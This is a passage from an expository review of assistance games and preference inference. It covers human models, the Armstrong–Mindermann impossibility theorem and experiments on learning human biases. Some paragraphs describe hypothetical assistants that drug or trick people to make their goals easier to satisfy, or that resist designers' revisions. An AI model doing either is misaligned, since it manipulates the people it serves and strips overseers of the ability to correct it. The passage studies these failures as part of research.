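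Christiano accepts that the problem is manageable in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple noise model is roughly right. The Google Maps work supports this, since it improved route quality with a model of this kind. He doubts that the approach would work for designing a city or running a company. He also argues that describing how people fall short of rationality is probably no easier than describing all of human behaviour. But assistants don't seem to need such a complete description. The temptation model crudely describes one weakness, and it was enough to reverse the conclusion about lunch. An assistant needs to understand the errors that affect the decisions it will make, which may be few for a narrow assistant.

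### Errors about actions, information and plans

Steinhardt and Evans describe three ways a human model can go wrong besides psychological bias. The first is to misjudge what a person is able to do. An assistant that wrongly thinks a person could have taken some action may infer that she values not taking it. Even deciding what counts as an action can be contentious. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values. A system that uses a ready-made classifier to label actions in video has an answer to this question built in. It can't learn a better one from the footage, because the footage doesn't show the mental processes that connect values to movements.

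The assistant can also be wrong about what a person knows, as the navigation app was about the cyclist who had not heard that the main road had reopened. Someone might take a drug that is widely known not to work because he believes in it, because he picked up the wrong pill, or because he likes the side effects. Each explanation implies different preferences. The assistant may also mistake forgetfulness for a preference, and infer that a person who keeps forgetting her passwords enjoys resetting them.

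Long-term plans cause a subtler problem. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. The hypothesis that she likes boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. The hypothesis that she is working towards the goal is 100% accurate if the assistant models her plan perfectly, but a small error in the model can bring its accuracy below 99%. A system that selects hypotheses by predictive accuracy may then choose the wrong one, and predict that she will carry on with the boring task when a short cut appears. The available data make this worse, because internet companies mostly hold short records of many people, and even a long record of one student may include her reading course notes every night but not the exam.

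Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* compares this kind of error to fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. The best line depends on which stretch of the curve the data come from, and more points from the same stretch don't help. One commenter replies that an AI capable of scientific work would try other shapes, notice that a curve fits better and switch.

The reply works whenever the error shows up in predictions. It would deal with the straight line, and with the 100-day plan once a short cut appeared. Steinhardt similarly suggests judging an inferred value by how well it predicts behaviour in many different situations, including hypothetical ones. But the inference that Bob values smoking passes that test. Steinhardt and Evans also mention relying on the choices people make after long reflection, advice or a trial period. Designers would then have to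 specify what counts as good reflection. That may be easier than modelling every human weakness, but it still requires a rule connecting behaviour to values.

The same problem affects the comparisons that companies use to train language models. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may split almost evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that is hard to notice. The standard model, the two-option Boltzmann formula with a fixed β, treats both cases as a small difference in quality.

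Xing shows that this can reverse a ranking. Suppose answer A is best, B is second and C is worst. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious beside B and easy to miss beside A. The majority is right about every pair. But if raters see each pair equally often, the standard model ranks B above A. It can fit B's large margin over C only by giving B a high score, and A has no margin that large. More votes of the same kind would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong order.

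Xing found that the margins in votes on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two chatbots, do not add up as they would if each chatbot had a single score. The discrepancy was larger than chance would produce. This is good evidence that the standard model is wrong about these votes, but weaker evidence that limited attention is the reason, because voters with different tastes could produce the same pattern.

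A human model also has to cover behaviour that the assistant causes. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* describes a hypothetical assistant that can drug or trick a person, after which she pursues a different goal. A good human model would treat the later behaviour as a result of the drug. Under another model that fits the same behaviour, she always wanted one thing if undrugged and another if drugged. An assistant with this second model would drug her whenever the drugged goal was easier to satisfy. The fixed θ was supposed to remove any reason to steer people towards easy goals, but it gives no protection if the human model wrongly includes the effects of manipulation in θ. Designers cannot count on a preference for simple explanations to prevent this, since a person on heroin may be simpler to describe as someone who wants heroin than as the person she was before.

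### Where the regress stops

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) says that writing down rules for inferring preferences, instead of the preferences themselves, kicks the can "up a meta-level". Designers can add a prior over human models, and a prior over those priors, but they eventually have to run a finite program whose top-level assumptions are fixed. The move helps only if they are more likely to get those assumptions right than to get the values right directly.

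Russell disagrees with the critics in a written exchange that the article reports. He thinks a programmer who is asked to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, and instead writes an algorithm for square roots and proves it correct, has made real progress. By the critics' reasoning, he says, all of computer science merely moves problems up a level.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the strongest critics of assistance games, agrees that a program for correctly learning all human preferences would almost certainly be much shorter than one that spelled the preferences out. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* had already called this plausible. Both sides therefore accept that specifying values indirectly could be a large gain, and the regress alone does not refute assistance games.

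They disagree about whether anyone can find the rule. Yudkowsky says nobody knows one, and he expects any rule stated in English to be either too vague to mean anything or lethal if a machine followed it. According to Arbital, critics had immediately shot down every formal proposal up to 2017. Those proposals had to keep a superintelligence safe without human correction, so their failure is weaker evidence about an assistant that plans routes or orders lunch.

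Russell's analogy is weaker than it looks in one respect. Anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, and the definition of a square root makes a proof possible, but there is no comparable check on θ. The temptation model has only two numbers, 95% and 80%, which is much less to write down than everything a person likes to eat, but a simple rule is not necessarily one that people know to be right. If the designers had thought that people who want fruit give in only 50% of the time, the same ten days would have favoured cake by 1.7 to 1. They would eventually notice that neither 95% nor 50% matched her actual rate of 80%. But they could correct the model either by raising the 50%, which would suggest that she wants fruit, or by lowering the 95%, which would suggest that she wants cake.

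Russell replies that an AI could become certain of a very bad goal only if its prior ruled out everything better. This isn't true of the prior over θ alone, since the first canteen assistant began with even odds on fruit and still became almost certain of cake. Russell's claim is closer to the truth if the prior also covers human models, because an assistant with a single human model has in effect given every other model a probability of zero. Designers can reduce that risk by including many models, but they also have to decide how much weight each one gets, as the canteen table shows.

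*The Specification Trap* argues that the danger lies in closure, when a specification stops changing in response to the people it governs. If designers could keep revising the human model, they would not have to get it right the first time. But a capable assistant might not let them revise it, which is the problem of fully updated deference. The harm from an uncorrected mistake would then depend on how far a small error in the human model can spread. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

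## The view between: a statement of the problem that needs a good enough human model

Some researchers accept that everything depends on the human model and still value assistance games. Rohin Shah, who argued for letting an assistant learn and act in one plan, has called them "math poetry about what we want". He calls coherent extrapolated volition poetry in English about the same thing. That is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Neither shows how to build such an AI. Shah expects that the assistant would behave well if designers got the human model and the set of possible reward functions exactly right, but nobody knows how to do that.

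Critics also object that an assistant ends up maximising a fixed reward function, which is what made the standard model dangerous. Shah thinks this fear comes from expecting the fixed function to be wrong, whereas an assistant would have strong reasons to get it right. If it had a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand on one question would take up a millionth of its time. The delay would be worthwhile if the answer had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the remaining years. But waiting for more evidence helps only if the assistant reads that evidence correctly. The first canteen assistant misread what it saw, so a thousand years of lunches would only have made it more confident in its mistake about cake.

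### Assistance games as a problem statement

Christiano has suggested that the best objection to CIRL may be that it restates the alignment problem. On this reading, CIRL is a reasonable way to explain the problem to AI researchers without talking about killer robots, but people should compare it with other problem statements, not with proposed solutions. Christiano wasn't sure that Yudkowsky or the other critics hold this view. Someone can also hold it and still like the framework. One researcher who agreed with Christiano had found it much easier to discuss alignment with AI researchers by pointing to one precise mathematical object than to a cluster of blog posts.

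On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell similarly describes assistance games as a way to study the limits on what people can communicate about their goals. If even the best pair of policies leaves the assistant ignorant of something the human cares about, a better algorithm won't help, and the designers have to allow more interaction before the assistant acts. He contrasts this with a model of corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) by Nate Soares and colleagues, which has no human in it and so gives the machine no source of further information about what people want.

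Two papers from July 2026 use the assistance game as their problem statement, and the details of each version affect how much the assistant relies on a human model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* includes a task in which a robot helps a person build a structure out of blocks. The analysis leaves out moves such as placing a new block far from the others, because they are exponentially less likely whatever the person wants. This is an assumption about people, and a distracted builder could violate it. In the version that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the assistant never sees θ but does learn what reward each round earned, which the original game rules out. The assistant can then learn by trial and error which responses work, so it relies less on a human model. A real user's reward can't be observed this way, so designers would have to estimate it from ratings or purchases, and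 interpreting those requires a human model.

### How much error an assistant can tolerate

Shah worries that assistance games may have narrow safety margins. A slightly wrong human model could produce a slightly wrong reward function, and a powerful machine that maximised it might cause a catastrophe if human values are fragile, so that missing one part ruins the rest. But Shah isn't sure this would happen, because people provide a great deal of evidence that they don't want to be murdered, and it is hard to see which small mistake would make a machine miss it. Christiano also thinks that realistic uncertainty about what people want is very unlikely to lead an AI to kill everyone.

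A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a poor human model underrates the evidence, raising the odds that people want to live by only 10% each time someone looks before crossing a road or runs from a fire. After 1,000 independent observations, the odds have still grown by a factor of more than 10⁴¹. The model can be wrong about the strength of every observation and still reach the right conclusion, because nearly all of them support that conclusion. The canteen assistant's evidence was mixed, with eight cake days and two fruit days, so its conclusion depended on how much each kind of day counted, which its model got wrong.

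Evidence about survival is far more one-sided than evidence about lunch, although some people smoke and climb mountains. The argument covers only preferences with such one-sided evidence. A machine could learn that people want to live and still be badly wrong about what kind of life they want. If narrow margins were the only difficulty, Shah would want a large part of the field to work on assistance games while others looked for approaches with wider margins.

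### Whether speech can repair inference from actions

Another researcher in the same discussion raised a case in which actions provide very little evidence. Suppose a machine has to work out how people rank permanent slavery, a universe full of rats in constant pleasure, and a humane utopia. If it learns only from purposeful behaviour, it has to judge by how people's actions change the chances of each future, and most actions hardly change them. Assuming Boltzmann rationality makes this worse. If a short computer program could bring about utopia, the model predicts that someone who valued utopia highly would probably spend today writing it. People answer their emails instead because nobody knows how to write such a program, but a machine that took the model literally would count this as evidence that they don't want utopia. The researcher expected small, plausible changes in the human model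 to alter the inferred ranking a great deal.

Shah agreed that Boltzmann rationality would be a poor model of people's muscle movements, but argued that any realistic assistant would also learn from speech, and people can tell it that slavery would be terrible. Although the assistant couldn't trust everything they said, Shah thought a long effort to model how speech relates to preferences might plausibly lead to acceptable results. The other researcher replied that words are vague. Asking people to compare two courses of events has its own problem, because they need accurate information about what happens in each, and a machine may understand those events much better than they do. Shah left that problem to future research.

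Hadfield-Menell's comparison of demonstrations with codes helps explain the disagreement. A robot that learns from demonstrations assumes only that people can roughly do what they want and that their mistakes are related to how bad those mistakes are. In theory, this limits how badly the robot can go wrong. A code, like the routes in the lava game, can convey far more, but some mismatches between the person's code and the robot's would make the robot minimise what the person wants. He calls the task of agreeing on a code a "preference specification specification problem". Ordinary language is safer than an arbitrary code because its conventions are widely shared, but the example of the polite guest who says she would love to come to a dull party shows that sharing a language isn't enough.

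Some experimental evidence suggests that speech narrows down the explanations of a choice. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used data from 72 people who explained their reasoning aloud before each of 19 choices between risky options. A language model then wrote candidate models of each person, either from the choices alone or from the choices and the transcripts. Adding the transcripts improved the best model's fit to held-out choices for 59.7% of people, and changed which family the best model belonged to for 69.4%. Many people who had seemed, from their choices alone, to compare two options directly now seemed to weigh up the gains, losses and probabilities within each option first.

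This supports Shah only modestly. The transcripts did not improve the fit for about two people in five. Several kinds of model can fit 19 choices almost equally well, so some of the changes of model family may be due to chance. Even with a more accurate model of how someone chose a gamble, we still don't know whether she chose the one she really wanted.

### Can cognitive science keep pace?

According to Christiano's account of a conversation, Russell hopes that nobody needs a perfect human model. Russell accepts that inferring people's goals may be very hard in the limit, but thinks cognitive science might keep up with AI. The best human model at any time would then be good enough for the AI systems of that time, and people would be happy for those systems to act on the current best guess about human values. A system that runs a hospital needs a much better model of people than a route planner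 does, but that model isn't needed until somebody builds the hospital system.

Christiano finds this mostly plausible if assistance games are only a brief stopgap, or if AI does most of the cognitive science. These conditions make sense because human psychologists work slowly, and a rapidly improving AI would eventually outpace them unless their research sped up too. Shah has suggested that designers could use an AI's own abilities to build a better human model while they can still turn it off.

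Cognitive science can now be highly automated for simple tasks. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system of language-model agents that proposes theories of how people choose. It designs experiments to distinguish the theories, runs them on people recruited online and revises the weaker theory. The participants chose between two products that several experts of differing reliability had rated. Over five cycles and 250 participants, the mean squared error of AutoCog's best theory fell from 0.093 to 0.0097. AutoCog also found that each extra point in a rating matters less to people than the one before, and a further study with new participants confirmed this.

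AutoCog's results on simulated choices are less encouraging for Russell's hope. When the simulated people followed a textbook strategy without errors, the best theory predicted their choices about as well as the true strategy did. Yet a language model rated how closely the discovered theories matched the true mechanism, and the average was only 0.70 out of 1. The average fell to 0.53 when coin flips replaced three-quarters of the responses. AutoCog also had trouble with some strategies psychologists wouldn't expect. It needed 20 cycles instead of five to approximate simulated people who went against the majority of the experts, and its predictions were still much less accurate.

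*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may predict behavior very well yet misrepresent the process that produces it. Its system rejects models that break the causal rules of a task, for example by using an outcome the person could not yet have seen. This removes impossible explanations, but not those that are possible and still wrong. Another automated system, in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), found better-fitting models in three classic areas of cognitive science, but two of these models were much more complex than the ones it started with. That complexity would make it harder for designers to decide which parts of a model describe people's mistakes.

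Researchers can recognise a bad choice more easily in a laboratory, where someone choosing between rated products is presumably trying to pick the better one. An assistant can't start from the person's goal, because that is what it is trying to find out. Christiano grants that progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thinks it much more likely to produce the answer "Your question wasn't well defined." Russell hopes for a better description of behaviour and a way to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Automation has made the first more realistic than it was when Christiano set his conditions, but it has done much less for the second.

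### Where narrow domains end

A good enough model may already exist for some tasks. *What is narrow value learning?* defines the narrow approach as producing the behaviour people want in a limited domain, without expecting that behaviour to carry over to new circumstances. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* gives the example of an assistant that learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and wants to avoid inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious learner would know the user's long-term preferences so well that it could keep pursuing them after the user died.

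A domain is narrow in the relevant sense when people's false beliefs, weaknesses and long-term plans make little difference to what they do in it. Even a trivial task can fall outside such a domain. Steinhardt and Evans think that a simple model suits people choosing their favourite photos from a display, because everything relevant is in front of them. It can fail for someone who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, because the choice depends on what the person believes, as it did for the cyclist who had not heard about the road. Lunch at the canteen is also a small matter, but the simple model fails there because of temptation.

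Hadfield-Menell warns against a "presumption of narrowness". In an assistance game, an assistant that can only design computer chips will mostly learn what its user wants from a chip. This seems narrow, but if people use the chips to mine cryptocurrency, the design also affects the environment, and the assistant needs to know how much the user cares about that. His real-world example is Facebook, whose systems measured how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted doing so. Companies take a long time to discover such a gap and fill it.

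A narrow assistant might still be useful for much more than small tasks. Arbital suggests that it could learn a few robust preferences, such as the wish to stay in effective control of one's AI systems, and pursue them as resourcefully as it could. It would not need to settle questions on which people's intuitions conflict, and it could keep asking as circumstances changed. This is the most promising way to extend the narrow approach, but it needs a reliable definition of "effective control", since a person who can switch off a machine but doesn't understand what it is doing has control in only one sense.

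Whether a good enough human model is attainable, and how much an assistant needs one, depends on five disputed questions:

1. Can an assistant learn the human model from behaviour, or do designers have to supply part of it?
2. How far can a small error in the human model mislead the assistant? Russell told Astral Codex Ten that a utility function 0.1% different from the true one would still give people at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. Yudkowsky expects the error to be far larger.
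3. Does uncertainty about θ keep a machine open to correction when its human model is wrong? The researcher Ivan Vendrov has defended this approach against the charge that the uncertainty runs out.
4. Do teaching and conversation reduce the assistant's reliance on an assumed model, or do they need equally strong assumptions?
5. Does a human model learned from data work at scale, given Shah's doubt that assistance games suit systems built by scaling up deep learning?

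## Whether the human model can be learned from behaviour

Designers who can't write an accurate human model could let the assistant learn one from data, along with the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function R and a planner p. The planner, which contains all of the person's biases and limits, turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π when p(R) = π.

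The observer in their theorem, like the one in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, knows π completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise. It still has to pick one of many compatible pairs.

### One policy, endlessly many explanations

Suppose the canteen customer takes fruit every Monday and cake on the other four weekdays, which makes eight cakes in ten days. One sensible explanation is that she wants fruit every day, but her resolve lasts only until Tuesday. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that fit just as well:

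- An indifferent planner produces these lunches whatever reward function it receives, and her reward is zero for everything. She wants nothing.
- A greedy planner picks the option with the highest immediate reward. Her reward is 1 for fruit on Mondays and cake on other days, and 0 for anything else, so she never makes a mistake.
- An anti-greedy planner picks the option with the lowest immediate reward. Her reward is −1 for the lunches she eats and 0 for the others, so every lunch is a mistake.

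The same constructions work for any policy. Every reward function is compatible with her behaviour, even one on which she most wants soup, because an indifferent planner will still produce her actual lunches. Watching her in more environments, which can reduce some other ambiguities in IRL, doesn't help here because every compatible pair produces the same behaviour in every environment.

The gap also appears in Bayes' rule. To learn about R from π, the observer has to average over planners:

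P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Without P(p), the prior over planners, the left-hand side has no value.

An assistant without such a prior can't guarantee good results by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy σ the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible:

max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × (max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R))

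Under the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst policies, the best policy earns B, the worst earns W and the assistant's earns v, so the assistant's regret is B − v. If the person's reward function is instead the exact reverse, the regret is v − W. The two regrets add up to B − W, so at least one of them is half of that or more. If the right lunch is worth one unit more than the wrong one, an assistant that knows nothing about the customer's planner can do no better than toss a coin, which loses half a unit a day on average.

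### Why simplicity does not help

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Any compatible pair produces the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the policy's shortest program. Each degenerate pair needs only a few lines more than the policy's shortest program, so it is among the simplest explanations.

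Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward function in the sensible explanation of the lunches and have the planner reverse it back, the program is barely longer and produces the same behaviour, but the customer now wants to avoid fruit. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character long. Counting running time as well as length doesn't change the conclusion.

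Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of someone's planner has to include the strength of each bias in each situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The need for such detail makes the conjecture plausible. Even if it were false, the observer could not use simplicity to determine whether the customer wants fruit or wants to avoid it.

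The theorem concerns an observer who knows the human's behaviour perfectly but makes no normative assumption about which of it counts as a mistake. Real systems always rely on some assumption of this kind, so the practical question is how little needs to be assumed to infer the right preferences.

### Inferring preferences together with known biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) specifies the possible biases and infers their strength from the data. Its simulated diner walks around a grid containing a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. She may discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k = 1 and each step is a day, a person who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her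 today. She prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but changes her mind on the thirtieth day.

A naive diner does not foresee these reversals, so she takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated diner foresees them and takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. From a diner's path, the program jointly infers her preferences, her beliefs about which places are open, the strength and type of her discounting, and the noise in her choices.

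In one test, the diner ate doughnuts on two trips and took the long route to the café on another. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% said she preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points. Evans and colleagues regard this as support for their program, but such evenly divided answers are a weak standard for judging it. Another experiment gave clearer results. When 120 people knew that the diner was familiar with the area and had chosen the café before, they rated temptation the best explanation of her route.

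The program could infer how strongly a diner discounts the future only because the researchers had included discounting in its model of the diner. It would have to attribute any other bias to a preference, a false belief or noise.

Even an observer who knows a person's bias exactly may not be able to work out what would be best for that person. Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, the later benefits are worth 30, and going home is worth 0. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. From home, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive person buys the membership. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

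Suppose instead that she enjoys buying a membership (+1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets nothing from the benefits. She still values the purchase at 1 and exercising at −1, so her behaviour is the same, even with Boltzmann noise. But an assistant that adds up the rewards without discounting would advise her to exercise under the first reward function, for a total of 13, and to buy the membership and go home under the second, for a total of 1.

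Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises for every reward function in nearly all environments with a limited number of steps, whenever the assistant gives the next step a different weight than the person does. The result applies to one environment at a time, so observing her in a different one could still distinguish the two reward functions, for example by seeing whether she would pay for a pill with the same benefits as exercise. No such test could rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs.

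### Learning the planner itself

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, did without a list of biases. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and producing a policy. All their methods assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. Since that is not enough to escape the impossibility result, they added one of two further assumptions:

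- The researchers know what the person wants in some tasks. The network learns how she plans there, and the researchers then use it to infer her reward functions in the other tasks.
- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, and training then adjusts both the network and the inferred reward functions to fit her behaviour.

The tests used mazes on a 14 × 14 grid, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. There were 12 kinds of simulated person: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident, each with and without Boltzmann noise. An optimal planner then used the inferred reward function, and the score was the share of the maximum reward it collected.

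| Assumption | Average score, all 12 kinds | Optimal person | Optimal person with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person is optimal (neural planner) | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Person is Boltzmann-rational (neural planner) | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Same planner in every maze, some goals known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Same planner in every maze, close to optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Same planner in every maze, nothing more | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
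| Person is optimal (exact planner) | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming a fixed one. But the version that made neither of the further assumptions inferred almost worthless reward functions, even though it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls but not the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 64% for the version that assumed near-optimality. The exact planner recovered 98% of the reward but predicted only 26% of the actions, partly because several actions are often equally good. A designer who chose the human model that predicted best would have picked the one that had learned least about what the person wanted.

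Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate neural planner far outweighs the benefit of learning biases. That is true for the optimal person, where the score falls from 98% with an exact planner to about 87% with a neural one, but it is less clear for the whole group, because the exact planner does badly with some of the noisy people. Better neural planners could narrow the gap, but they would still need a further assumption. The experiment was also an easy test of the near-optimality assumption, since most of the simulated people were near-optimal.

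### People who plan only a few steps ahead

Another approach assumes a general reason for people's mistakes, which is that their planning is limited. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models people as searching for a plan until a budget of effort runs out, carrying out the partial plan, and then searching again. The size of the budget varies at random, and the search is noisy.

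In one of the test games, a player has to reach one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. A short-sighted player may use her only key on the first door and get stuck at the second. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that people watching such a player recognised which gem she wanted as soon as she opened the first door. A Boltzmann model shifted its estimate towards a different gem, the only one she could still reach, because it assumes that players have worked out the consequences of every move.

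Across ten recorded games, the limited planner's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight human observers, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the limited planner on games played by five people. Three-quarters of the way through, it ranked the player's true goal first 79% of the time in the gem game and 73% in a game of spelling words with blocks. It still worked under several kinds of wrong assumption about the player, but not all. When simulated players in the spelling game judged their progress by a cruder rule than the model assumed, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43%.

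Alanqary and colleagues added two more sources of error: confused goals (spelling "paer" for "pear") and slips such as dropping a block in the wrong place. In MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals*, Russell welcomes the earlier model as a step towards inferring people's goals from their behaviour by inverting the process that actually produces it.

This is progress on mistakes that come from not thinking far enough ahead. But the researchers gave the model between three and 20 possible goals, and each player wanted only one of them. The canteen customer can find the fruit without much planning, so a model that explains mistakes only by limited planning would take her choice of cake as evidence that she likes cake.

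### Candidate normative assumptions

Near-rationality, the most common normative assumption, rules out the anti-greedy planner but not the greedy one, under which the customer is perfectly rational and wants exactly the lunches she eats. Designers therefore have to restrict the reward functions too. In the maze experiments, rewards could depend only on the square the person was in, and the same planner had to explain their behaviour in thousands of mazes. Near-rationality is reasonable for tasks at which people mostly succeed, but it would mislead an assistant about someone who gives in to temptation four days out of five.

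A weaker version assumes only that people improve with practice. In the simplest setting that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study, an observer can then succeed by assuming that the learner's favourite action is whatever she did last. The observer's total regret is guaranteed to be at most one unit more than the bound on the learner's own. But because the observer copies her one step late, it has no way to do better than she does.

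Choices made under uncertainty can reveal more about people's preferences than choices made with all the facts. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions with incomplete information, and gives conditions under which an observer can identify exactly how they weigh one kind of mistake against another, even if they decide suboptimally. Suppose a doctor treats patients once the chance of disease reaches 20%. If the doctor judges those chances correctly, failing to treat a sick patient must seem four times as bad as treating a healthy one. The doctor's decisions about patients who are obviously sick or well would reveal nothing about this trade-off. But a doctor who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would treat the same patients if they misjudged a 20% chance of disease as 50%, so the observer still needs an assumption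 about which errors doctors make.

Tasks with known goals provide some of that information. A chess player is usually trying to win, and the imitation-based human model in *AssistanceZero* comes from a game in which the goal is a house plan. Researchers can see what errors people make in such tasks and look for the same errors elsewhere. Shah and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb in each domain. Someone's mistakes at chess, for example, are probably a poor guide to how she chooses lunch. Designers can at least test how well a planner transfers between two tasks whose goals they know. When a new task's goal is unknown, they have to judge whether the task is similar enough to the known ones.

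Armstrong and Mindermann are more hopeful about using people's frequent agreement about one another's mistakes. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. These assumptions seem to appear early. In an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello that MIT CSAIL describes, an 18-month-old watched a man with his arms full of books bump into a closed cabinet, then went and opened the doors for him. An assistant could learn this shared sense of what counts as a mistake from people's judgements, much as Evans and colleagues used such judgements to check their program.

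That would replace a theory of error with a survey of opinions about error. A survey is easier to produce, but the opinions vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and experiments in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People can also agree and still be wrong, since researchers discovered many biases only recently. Shared judgement is probably good enough for a man with his hands full, but for Bob, the smoker who would refuse an effective treatment, designers would have to decide whose opinion counts.

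An observer might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls with a very strong hand. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two motives correspond to exactly opposite reward functions but lead to the same action. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether her decision depended on the cards or on his confidence. But the observer would first need to know what the relevant activity in her brain represents, which nobody can yet work out.

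Each of these assumptions leaves some judgement with the designers. Even a modest assumption can help a lot, as in the maze results, where assuming near-optimality raised the average score from 2.6% to 86.4%. The regress can therefore end with a useful assumption when people mostly succeed at a task or agree about what failure looks like.

### People without a complete or stable θ

All of these methods assume that there is a θ to find. Two papers from December 2025 renewed doubts about this assumption. *The Specification Trap* argues that some values have no common scale. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines what happens when people have to choose anyway. The comparisons used to train language models make people pick an answer even if they consider the two answers incomparable. They may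 then pick different answers on different days, which makes them look irrational to the assistant.

A small bonus can sometimes reveal whether two options are equally good or incomparable. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose a job near her parents or a job abroad, and the employer abroad then adds a bonus worth one unit of reward. If the jobs had been equally good, a Boltzmann model with β = 2 would predict that she chooses the one abroad 88% of the time. If she is still equally likely to choose either, the jobs were probably incomparable. An assistant that assumes she has a complete reward function would have to conclude instead that she chooses carelessly.

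Benavoli and colleagues keep the assistance game but drop the requirement that people can rank every pair of options. *The Specification Trap* argues that this kind of solution runs into difficulty when the system has to act. If several options remain and none clearly beats the others, the system must use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. This is a serious problem for content moderation, where free expression may conflict with users' safety in post after post. It matters less for a personal assistant, which can book a flight without ranking its user's possible careers and can leave the choice of career to her.

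Preferences may be unstable as well as incomplete. Unless people discount exponentially, their preferences can reverse just because time has passed. The woman at the gym has a complete and unchanging reward function, but she wants to exercise when she buys the membership and wants to go home when she arrives. Skalse and Abate describe several defensible accounts of what is best for her. She could stick to her original plan, or she could foresee her change of mind and never buy the membership. An assistant can't work out from her reward function alone which of these to help her do.

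One reply is that an approximate reward function can be useful even if it isn't exactly true of anyone. According to Rawat and Rust, economists and IRL researchers both know that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and both generally assume that people are rational. Economists still use these models to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so its past offers little evidence about the effects of a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred Danish consumers' preferences from their car purchases and sales, and predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would raise revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and leave most people better off.

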